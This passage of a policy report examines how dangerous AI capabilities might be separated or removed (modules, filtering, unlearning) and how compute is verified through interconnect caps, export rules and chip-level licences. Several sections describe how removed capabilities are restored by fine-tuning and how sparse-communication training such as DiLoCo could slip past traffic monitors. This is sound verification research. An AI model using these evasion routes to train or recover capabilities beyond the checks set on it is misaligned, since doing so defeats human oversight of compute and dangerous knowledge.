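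*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) turns the reserved weights into separate modules. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch on any combination of the four, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. The modules performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

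Roland and colleagues measure what remains of a capability after removal as a share of normal training. With labels on only half the data, the model without a given module predicted text on that module's subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% figure may overstate how much knowledge of the subject remains, because much of it may reflect general command of language, which helps to predict any text and matters less in larger models. The researchers also tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped adversary to recover more.

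A module suits a separation rule because it can be handled somewhat like a service. An operator could keep the virology module on a restricted cluster and serve the rest of the model to the public, and an inspector could check which files each cluster held. But the module is easy to copy. In the version with 800 million weights, each module had 49 million, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Turning a module back on also restores the full capability without any training. The method separates only the use of a capability, because the cluster that trained the model held the whole model, including every module.

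Tests on larger models have begun, with less clear results. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used the technique on models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. But it targeted unwanted behaviors learned late in training, and it added removable parts to a finished model whose original weights stayed fixed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moved hazardous knowledge in existing mixture-of-experts models into added experts. In one case, removing those experts lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only 1.8 points. The score on WMDP fell from 81.8% to 62.9%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice questions, so the model retained much of the hazardous knowledge.

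### Training the parts separately

A more thorough approach keeps the training apart as well. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organisations to build a model together without showing one another their data. Each owner copies the same public model of 7 billion weights, adds an expert, and trains only that expert, on 50 billion tokens of private data. Because every expert has learned to work with the same public model, the owners can combine them afterwards. The full model has eight experts, including the public one, and 37 billion weights.

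Training the experts separately suits a separation rule unusually well, since they can come from different clusters and companies. Removing an expert also completely removes the influence of its data, but not necessarily the ability, because the public model or another expert may have learned the same thing elsewhere. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little otherwise. The public model already scored 76.0 on the news test and the full model 80.7, so there was little news ability to lose. In mathematics the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5, so withholding the mathematics expert might matter far more. Some ability would probably remain, since an expert trained on educational texts scored 13.6 in mathematics on its own.

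The clean division is harder to maintain in later training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, use software tools and solve problems by trial and error. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked at this stage. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when they could change, and reinforcement learning required even fewer restrictions on what could change. The developers then averaged the altered layers across all the experts, so removing one expert later does not remove its contribution to the shared layers.

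### Erasing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning takes the least compute because it starts from a finished model. A common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals on text about the forbidden subject and is meant to preserve them on other text. The model then does badly on tests of that subject but relearns it quickly. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues restored the model's knowledge of biology with 50 steps of fine-tuning, a seventh of the number needed to restore it after their own method.

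*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares unlearning with two kinds of filtering and a new method. Medicine was the forbidden subject, and biology was a neighbouring subject worth keeping. In the new method, the model trains on filtered text, but every 50 steps it takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical documents. The results below are for models of about a billion weights. The first two columns of figures show how much higher the loss on test questions was than an unfiltered model's. The last shows how much medical text the model had to train on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

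| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 100,000 |
| Filtering single tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 230,000 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | +4.69 | +1.13 | 150,000 |
| Suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression during training was 14 times harder to undo than unlearning. Unlearning did the most damage to medical knowledge, though, so it would rank first if only the finished models were tested. All the methods also damaged knowledge of biology, which shares much of its content with medicine.

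The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest models to 20 in the largest. It is still small in absolute terms, because training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or less than half a minute on one H100 running at half its 16-bit speed. The test may understate the protection somewhat, because the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after longer fine-tuning.

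Methods applied after training have one advantage over filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, and found that it made the model fail even when the answer was in the prompt. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective, while it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. A customer who adapts a model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the circuit-breaking protection by accident. Combining filtering and circuit breaking covered more cases, but no combination held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

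### Biology and hacking

These methods work best on knowledge that a model can get only from a small, recognisable set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works for scientific facts but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no precise information. Much of dangerous biology is factual, and a model cannot easily deduce the properties of a particular virus from novels and legal texts.

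Even so, the boundaries between areas of biology are not sharp. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. This moved its predictions for viral proteins 63% of the way to those of the unfiltered model, which had not been fine-tuned on such measurements.

Hacking is probably much harder to separate. To find a security flaw, a model must work out what a program does and where its author made a mistake, and programmers need the same skill to fix their code. A filter could remove reports of past attacks from the training data, but a user could supply the missing facts in the prompt, and the model would still learn to read code from the rest. Removing enough code to prevent that would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

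The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built leaves open whether hacking ability can be kept apart. The module learned from cybersecurity research papers, while the core of the model learned from general code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text, which showed that it had lost knowledge of the literature, but not whether it had become any worse at breaking into computers. They warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

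### One model with two levels of access

Companies that sell access to their most capable models have so far restricted who can use certain capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in those fields, and only certain US organisations can use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

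Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that in the previous version, Fable 5, certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that could not complete them. However, the weights that had the capability were still running on the service.

This arrangement restricts access to the capability without removing it from the weights served to the public. If a rule barred advanced hacking capability from public clusters and Mythos 5.1 had that capability, an operator could not serve Fable 5.1 at all. A thief who copied Fable's weights, or an administrator who could switch off its safeguards, would have Mythos without those safeguards. The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber features OpenAI restricts, unless OpenAI serves different weights to the public.

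Access control still has advantages. It keeps the model useful for trusted customers, the company can adjust it within hours, and outsiders cannot freely fine-tune weights they never receive. A rule about access would need to cover who the users are, how the safeguards are set and how the weights are secured, and its success would depend heavily on the operator.

To separate the capability itself, a company would need to put different weights on different clusters. Shilov and colleagues note that their method yields two models from one run, one from before the deletion and one from after it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest that a developer could make a trusted version by training the sensitive material back into a filtered model, at reasonable cost. For companies that keep their weights private, O'Brien and colleagues propose the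 simpler approach of serving a filtered model to everyone and giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. This works because a filtered model can still use whatever it reads, which is otherwise the chief weakness of filtering. A database has files and permissions, so an operator can move it to another cluster as easily as it can move the translation service.

### Drexler's services and Aguirre's three properties

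Two authors have argued that AI could develop in a form that is easier to divide. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler expects AI to remain a collection of services, each carrying out a bounded task with limited time and resources. He disputes the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. One service might design a circuit, another test it, and others develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, while people decided how to combine them. On this view, a rule could assign services to different machines much as an operator assigns ordinary software.

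Capabilities are hard to keep apart mainly because developers get better results by training one model on everything. Today's translation, programming and tutoring services may all call the same weights with different instructions, so they can be separate software and still share every capability. *FlexOlmo* gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost when the model itself is divided. In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 47.8, while a comparable model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 but used twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, the undivided model scored 46.3. The loss from division was therefore tolerable in that test, but the experts did much worse on their own than in combination. The code expert averaged 27.5, below the 36.9 of the public model from which it started.

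Drexler could reply that bounded tasks make AI safer even when services share weights, because a system that stops after each job has less opportunity to pursue plans of its own. That seems right, but a rule based on this argument would have to control a system's permissions and running time, and would not keep a capability off a cluster.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow AI with one or two of these properties but not all three. Protein-folding programs, which are highly intelligent in one field but have no autonomy, would remain available. So would self-driving cars, which act by themselves but can do little except drive, and general assistants that wait for instructions.

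Aguirre's proposal is less demanding for developers than removing a subject from the weights, but autonomy is easy to add. A model that is already general and intelligent can get much of the third property, autonomy, from a short program that lets it use tools, keep notes and call itself repeatedly. The program may run on ordinary computers far from the AI chips. A rule could forbid the program on a given cluster, and an inspector could look for it there, but anyone with the weights or unrestricted access to the model could write another. Aguirre's boundary would be more secure if it limited intelligence or generality, which are properties of the model itself. He also wants caps on computing power, which do not depend on how someone uses the model afterwards.

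### A test for drafters

Before writing a rule about a capability, the drafter can ask the developer to demonstrate four things on the actual model.

1. The model fails tests of the capability, both from memory and with relevant text in the prompt.
2. It still fails after fine-tuning, on unrelated text as well as on the forbidden subject, up to a stated amount of data and computation.
3. The tests measure the capability, and a model that has it clearly does better than one that lacks it.
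4. The model keeps neighbouring abilities that lawful users need.

The amount of fine-tuning in the second requirement should match what the people the rule is meant to stop could do. A $100 budget is too weak a test for an open model, which anyone can download, yet filtering has not reliably withstood even that much fine-tuning when the data was available. If a model stays on the operator's machines and customers may not fine-tune it, resistance to ordinary adaptation by the developer could be enough.

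Benchmark scores can be a poor measure of a model's capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model could appear to have knowledge that it lacked. They removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The three original models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* scored between 79% and 83% on WMDP's biology questions but only between 51% and 59% on its cyber questions. Because the cyber scores had less room to fall, a drop to the level of guessing would be a weaker signal there. It would also be little evidence about practical hacking ability. Maiwald and colleagues likewise note that no benchmark yet connects their protein scores to biological risk.

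For the fourth requirement, an average over all subjects will hide most of the harm. The comparison by Glarou and Jaggi shows why the drafter should ask for results in the closest lawful field, here biology, and let people who work in that field choose some of the questions.

A model filtered to exclude virology might pass the test on a closed public service with no web search. It would probably fail the first requirement once the operator added search, and the second once the developer released the weights. Current evidence suggests that an advanced programming model with its hacking skill removed would have difficulty meeting the first or fourth requirement. If a capability fails the test, the rule should apply to every copy of the model that has it, including versions with stricter safeguards. The drafter can then choose between keeping the whole model off public clusters and accepting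 a rule about access.

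## Limiting the connections between chips

An operator can keep chips out of large training runs by slowing the links between pods, which are small groups of chips with very fast internal links. Training a large model across many pods requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while serving a finished model requires almost no exchange between them. An interconnect limit caps this traffic at a level that is enough for serving but makes large-scale training impractically slow. The verifier only needs to measure how much data passes between pods and doesn't need to see its contents.

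### Traffic in training and in serving

In a large training run, each pod typically holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After each step, the copies have calculated different corrections to the weights, or gradients. The pods exchange and average these so that every copy starts the next step with the same weights. For a model with a trillion weights and 2 bytes per gradient:

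size of one exchange = 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 TB

time over a 1 Gbit/s link = 16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) take ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for one training step. At that pace, the pods would compute for ten seconds and then wait more than four hours, so the run would take about 1,600 times as long.

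Pods that serve a model receive prompts and return replies, and have no gradients to exchange. A pod that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends out 40 kB/s, which is 0.03% of what the same link can carry. Prompts add to this traffic, and a chatbot's prompts are often far longer than its replies, but text takes up little bandwidth.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same comparison with published figures for Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. In ordinary training, a pod of 128 H100s would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. Serving the model would take only 85 kB/s, about 1.5 million times less. The serving figure is rough because it is scaled up from a test on 16 chips, but the gap would still be wide even if the figure were far off.

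Training and serving a large model both require fast connections between the chips in a pod. The model does not fit on one chip, so the chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another. A tight limit between individual chips would cripple both uses, so the limit has to apply between groups of chips, each large enough to serve the model.

The difference in traffic also depends on how developers train their models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) called fast links between chips crucial for large-scale training, but warned that training over slow links might become possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. It suggested that regulators might then have to look for data centres instead, or control the high-capacity switches that join chips.

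### Fixed sets, traffic caps and serving pods

The simplest design is the fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. The manufacturer or installer assigns each chip to a small group. Chips in the same group communicate at full speed, while all other traffic passes through a much slower connection. A buyer of fifty sets has fifty small computers that cannot efficiently work as one large one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a looser version that replaces permanent groups with an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or the total bandwidth between them. Permanent sets are harder to undo, especially if the chips themselves enforce them, but also harder to enlarge when models outgrow them.

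A second design uses ordinary network equipment to cap the traffic between pods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version for pods of 128 chips, in which the operator replaces the fast links between pods with ones that carry 1 Mbit/s (125 kB/s) in each direction. Inspectors then check that there are no other connections. They would have to check for radio links as well as cables, because even 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could let a pod join a distributed training run. The paper suggests putting each pod in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

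At 1 Mbit/s, Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days to load, so the paper proposes a physical switch that allows fast transfers at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. It also notes that a limit that depends on network equipment is easy for inspectors to adjust, but just as easy for a state leaving the agreement to remove.

The cap also has to work against training that splits a model's layers among pods, with each pod passing its intermediate results to the next. These results are much larger than text. If each token takes 5,000 numbers of 16 bits, or 10,000 bytes, a link of 125 kB/s can carry 12.5 tokens a second. A single chain of pods would need about 2,500 years to process a trillion tokens.

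The third design, a vendor's proposal from 2026, limits memory as well as traffic. In Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the verifier and operator start from the largest model the site may serve, and the operator divides the machines into pods with just enough memory and storage to serve it. For a model of 6 trillion weights, the suggested pod is a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips with 13.5 TB of fast memory. A limiter holds each pod's outside connection to 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router approved by both parties sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact one another directly.

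The small memory makes it hard to train anything much bigger than the permitted model. Training takes roughly six to ten times as much memory as serving, because the chips must also store gradients and other working data. By Lucid's estimate, a model of 60 trillion weights would need at least 480 TB, or the memory of 36 pods. Those pods would have to pass intermediate results to one another in a set order, and the random router would usually deliver them to the wrong place.

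Lucid estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as on an unrestricted cluster. An AI system produced the analysis behind this figure, and the company has not yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it. The estimate could fall to about 25 times if the operator decided which pods each router serves, so the analysis recommends that an auditor control the assignment and regularly reshuffle it.

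This design would also change how operators serve models. A user's follow-up question would probably reach a different pod, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Pods also could not search the web or run code, so a program outside the pod would have to do so and send back the results as a new request. Lucid expects modest re-engineering for ordinary text services and more disruption for research, but says the effect of random routing on performance needs further study.

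### A trial on four chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a small working test of the second design in July 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers to represent pods. Each server had two Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. A 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link joined the servers, and a program on each one recorded the traffic.

The forbidden workloads used both servers to fine-tune either Llama 3.1 8B or a mixture-of-experts model. The permitted workloads answered text prompts and generated images and short videos. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to get a training run past the monitor with DiLoCo, a published method in which each server trains alone for many steps (500 in this test) before they combine their results.

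| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | None for long periods, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for network traffic at 1 MB/s and another at 2 GB in an hour. They consider the total volume more reliable than the momentary speed because the monitor took readings only every 15 seconds. The alerts would easily catch ordinary training. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

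The trial provides less evidence of how much a hard cap would slow training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that forbidden runs could not finish in a reasonable time at 1 MB/s, and they give a 100-fold slowdown as an example of a prohibitive delay. But they report traffic, not how long runs take under a cap. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the cap would slow ordinary training by more than 100-fold, but DiLoCo by less. Ordinary training moved 10 TB at about 2 GB/s, which takes 1.4 hours. At 1 MB/s, it would take about 116 days, or 2,000 times as long. The 100 GB that DiLoCo needed would take 28 hours, about 20 times as long as the original run.

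The effect of a cap on inference is also partly estimated from the traffic. Text generation stayed so far below 1 MB/s that a cap at that rate would hardly have affected it. Image generation came close to the limit with one request every two seconds, so a busy pod with dozens of faster chips would probably exceed it. Loading a model also exceeds the limit. At 2 bytes per weight, Llama 2 70B, the text model in the trial, would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, averaging over longer periods, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before they reach the pod.

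Engineers could install a monitor like the prototype in a few person-weeks, without new chips. It also reveals little about customers, because the operator can encrypt everything and the monitor counts data without reading it, whereas network taps usually record the content. The company Amodo has separately built a limiter that runs on network processors, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin take this as further evidence that the approach is feasible.

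Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses in their trial. The monitor is software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily make it report false figures. It watched only the connections used in the trial, whereas a real data centre also has management networks and other links. Four chips and small models are a poor substitute for a production cluster, where one model may run on dozens of chips across many servers. The text model ran on a single server, so the trial did not include traffic between servers running the same model. It also did not test experimental workloads, which account for much of the computing at AI companies, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are fairly confident that interconnect limits are promising, but less confident about the details.

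### Training that communicates rarely

The gap between training and serving looks so large partly because the calculation assumes an exchange of full gradients after every step. Developers have found ways to exchange gradients less often and to compress them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that each technique could cut traffic about 100-fold, and the two together about 10,000-fold. This would reduce Llama 3.1's requirement from 131 GB/s to 13 MB/s. The paper's cap of 1 Mbit/s allows for these reductions, and it calculated that training under the cap would still take about 100 times as long.

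That margin depends on how long the pods can go without an exchange. The calculation assumes 100 steps between exchanges. With 500, as in the MIRI trial, the same cap would make training only about 21 times slower, but large models may not learn well on that schedule. In the experiments the paper cites, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training, but a model with 1.1 billion did worse. The compression result came from fine-tuning, which may tolerate errors better than training from scratch. Lucid Computing adds that the largest public runs with such methods involved models with about 10 billion weights.

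The usual reply is to tighten the cap, but serving sets a lower bound, and that bound rises as chips get faster. Lucid calculates that its 72-chip pod could read up to 450,000 tokens a second, which at 4 bytes each requires 1.8 MB/s. The 1 Mbit/s cap from 2024 would let through only about 7% of that. Now suppose that pods train a trillion-weight model with ten-second steps, exchange results every 500 steps and compress them a hundredfold:

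20 GB ÷ 5,000 seconds = 4 MB/s

If both techniques worked fully at that scale, training would need only about twice the traffic of a busy text service, and no cap could separate the two with a comfortable margin. The published evidence does not establish that the techniques would work that well, but a verifier should treat the original factor of a million as the best case.

Lucid's looser cap of 1 Gbit/s would hardly affect this run, since the 20 GB would cross the link in under three minutes. Its design relies instead on the pods' limited memory. DiLoCo normally requires each pod to hold a full copy of the model in training, and the 60-trillion-weight model is far too large to fit. A trillion-weight model would fit, taking up 8 TB of a pod's 13.5 TB at 8 bytes per weight, the low figure that Lucid uses. Lucid maintains that the cap and router would still prevent an efficient run across many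 pods, but its estimates cover only models larger than the ones the pods serve. Its design is therefore much better suited to stopping the next generation of models than more models of the current size.

### Reinforcement learning and training inside a pod

Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so pods with capped connections could generate a model's attempts at its tasks while a smaller group of chips elsewhere updated the weights. The attempts are mostly text, so a link meant for text can carry them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore argues that communication limits alone would hardly slow such training, although stronger checks on what the chips compute and store probably could.

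Defenders of the limits can point out that the limits also slow the delivery of the new weights that the pods need. A full set for a trillion-weight model is again 2 TB. Sending it takes 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s, which might be tolerable, but 185 days at 1 Mbit/s. An update equal to 1% of the model, as LoRA can produce, is 20 GB and takes less than three minutes at the higher speed or 44 hours at the lower one. A trusted loading server would help, since the verifier could refuse unapproved weights and would notice an operator who kept asking to load new ones.

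Measurements do not yet settle whether interconnect limits would work. Gholipour and colleagues report the shares of time spent on generation, but these do not show how fast a model would learn under a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say interconnect limits might fail because of reinforcement learning and LoRA, but they tested neither. Lucid leaves fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside a single pod to a later system that would check outputs by rerunning samples.

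A cap does not limit training that stays inside one pod, and pods have become powerful. By Lucid's figures, a 72-chip pod performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, it would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit in the model clause above, in four days. It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft agreement's ban begins, after 40 days.

Smaller pods would slow this down but could not serve the largest models. At 16 bits per weight, for example, the largest Llama 3.1 model does not fit on a server with eight H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that an operator with only four chips in each pod and slow links between pods could show that it was not serving very large models efficiently. The limit could support a rule about the size of models in service, though it could not distinguish between two models of similar size.

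### Setting the limit

The three proposals with figures differ widely because they protect against different kinds of training.

| Proposal | Chips behind each limit | Cap on outside traffic | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 128 H100s | 1 Mbit/s each way | About 100 times for a model the size of Llama 3.1 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 8 Mbit/s (1 MB/s) | 100 times, given as an example |
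| Lucid Computing | 72 newer Nvidia chips | 1 Gbit/s each way | At least 350 times for a model ten times larger than the one served |

All of these caps are far below the 25 Gbit/s at which the model clause treats two groups of servers as one cluster. At 25 Gbit/s, a 2 TB exchange takes 11 minutes. If the groups exchanged results every 500 steps, they would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges, so the link would barely delay them. The clause forbids the two groups from working on one job, but its limit on link speed would not stop them. A drafter who wants the limit to be a physical barrier would need to set it much lower.

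Much of Lucid's allowance is for images, which take more data than text. Even with generous overhead, its text traffic comes to 5 or 6 MB/s, so a pod that serves only text could run on a tenth of the cap. Lucid's estimated slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so at that limit it would rise to about 3,500 times. Operators could accept tighter limits on most of their chips if they kept image services on separate pods. They would lose some flexibility, because text pods could no longer serve images when demand for them peaked.

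The following addition to the model clause would put these points into effect.

Each pod in a serving cluster may exchange no more than an agreed volume of data per hour with anything outside the pod. The verifier sets separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, based on the measured demand of the pod's declared service, and reviews them every six months. The operator may exceed these limits only to load approved weights through a server that the verifier has inspected. The operator may not connect the pod to anything else, by cable or by radio.

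The volume of traffic per hour is easier to check than its speed at any moment, but a limiter should also cap the speed so that traffic can't far exceed the allowance before anyone reads the meter. The verifier needs access to the building to confirm that the limiter is installed on every connection. Without that access, the verifier has to rely on the operator to report traffic honestly.

### Export rules on linked chips

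The first US export controls on AI chips used the speed of a chip's connections as one of their tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that test in October 2023 with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, from rebuilding.tech, later proposed limiting connections in another way, by selling chips in fixed sets or with restricted bandwidth, but warned that some such mechanisms might take years to develop securely.

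In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft US rule that would limit how some exported AI chips could be connected. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the version published in The Indian Express, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need an export licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, would have to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have to agree to use software that prevented anyone from linking them to other chips in a "cluster". Larger purchases would require assurances between governments, and those of 200,000 chips or more might require investment in US data centres or security guarantees.

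The reports do not specify what the software would have prevented. CNA's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, another version of the Reuters story, refers to a "larger" cluster, which suggests that the chips within one installation could still work together. In that case, 1,000 H100s at half their 16-bit speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. The condition would have prevented buyers from combining several small shipments into one large cluster, but not from doing sizeable training runs in each installation. It would also have depended on software running on the buyer's machines, a weakness that Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge in their own prototype, though good enough monitoring by the exporter could have made up for it.

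The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes an official who called all the reported discussions preliminary, and a former official who thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) described the draft as the administration's most substantive step towards a global strategy for chip exports.

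The export rule that took effect in November 2026 limits computing power for customers from the listed countries, and it applies this limit to "linked data centers" as a group. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. As summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the definition specifies no link speed, so two sites with only a slow connection might still count as linked. The main changes listed in that summary do not include an exemption for chips that cannot form clusters.

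The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest. Some companies may therefore separate their computing by customer, although the rule does not require it. Operators that already provide more than the limit to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date or face possible export restrictions.

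## Building limits into the chip

Interconnect limits depend on cables and routers, which an operator can rearrange after inspectors leave. Several researchers propose putting the limit in the AI chip, or in a sealed enclosure around it, so that the limit moves with the chip. The simplest of these hardware-enabled mechanisms can only stop a chip, while the most elaborate adds a second processor that checks the chip's work against a rule.

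The table lists five mechanisms, from the crudest to the most selective. The cryptographic key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign permissions. A chip can check the signature without access to the key.

| Mechanism | What it reads | Who holds the key | What it can forbid | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Whether a valid permission has arrived | A regulator or group of states | All use of the chip | A circuit design |
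| Time-limited licence | Clock cycles since the last licence | A regulator or group of states | Use after the licence runs out | A firmware design, and commercial licences for other chip features |
| Operation meter | The number of operations | Whoever sets the quota | Work beyond the quota | Counters that do not resist tampering |
| Approved-program list | The identity of the program and model | Whoever approves programs | Everything not on the list | Signed firmware, and a sketch for AI workloads |
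| Guarantee processor | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Whatever software can recognise from that data | Prototypes of some parts |

### Off-switches

A regulator cannot rely on sending a stop signal to a chip, because the chip's owner could disconnect or shield it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. He would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and lets it run only while the block has an allowance left.

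The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority, and the authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, raises its allowance by a set amount, and then subtracts one for each operation. An old licence is useless because every request contains a new random number. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working, which makes the chip's results faulty.

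Most of a block consists of circuitry for checking signatures, roughly 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the share that 10,000 blocks would take up is:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of such mechanisms, Ansari (2026) thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to add circuitry that hides secrets from anyone measuring power use and detects attempts to disrupt a check. Power measurement hardly threatens Petrie's main design, since its blocks store no secrets, but disruption does. But blocks ten times as large would take up only 5% of the chip, or 0.5% if the designer used 1,000 of them.

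The number of blocks is also the main defence against tampering. Someone who holds the chips could try to edit their circuits, but would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie designs against a secret project to unlock at least 10,000 chips with a budget of about $1 billion. A state that can interfere with manufacturing is a greater danger, because a flaw inserted at the factory affects every chip. Petrie would have auditors check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

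According to Ansari, nobody has yet built the design or tested it against physical attack. Even if it works, it cannot distinguish between workloads, so if the authority let the permissions lapse in the cluster with the chatbot and the night customer, both would stop. Under a separation rule, an off-switch could only be used to penalise a violation that a verifier had established by other means.

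### Licences for a limited time

An earlier design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), needs no new circuits. It would instead change the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions. The firmware would count ticks of the chip's clock and stop the chip when the count reached the number in the chip's licence. The licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains this number, the chip's identity and a serial number. The chip records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence twice. The method is called offline licensing because an owner can request and enter licences without connecting the chip to the internet.

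Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about eight days on an A100 running at 1.41 GHz. The 1,500 H100s in the example could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in eight days of continuous work, so a regulator who discovered the run on its first day and refused to renew the licences could still be too late.

Shorter licences would help, but a chip may have secure memory for the serial numbers of only tens or hundreds of licences. If it can record 100 in five years, each licence has to last at least 18 days. The chip could instead send a new request each time, as in the off-switch design. Owners could also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more.

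A regulator can attach conditions to renewing a chip's licence, although the licence itself does not restrict which workloads the chip runs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest renewing licences only when auditors have evidence that the chips complied with the rule. For instance, a verifier could check a serving cluster's traffic records each week before renewing its licences for the following week.

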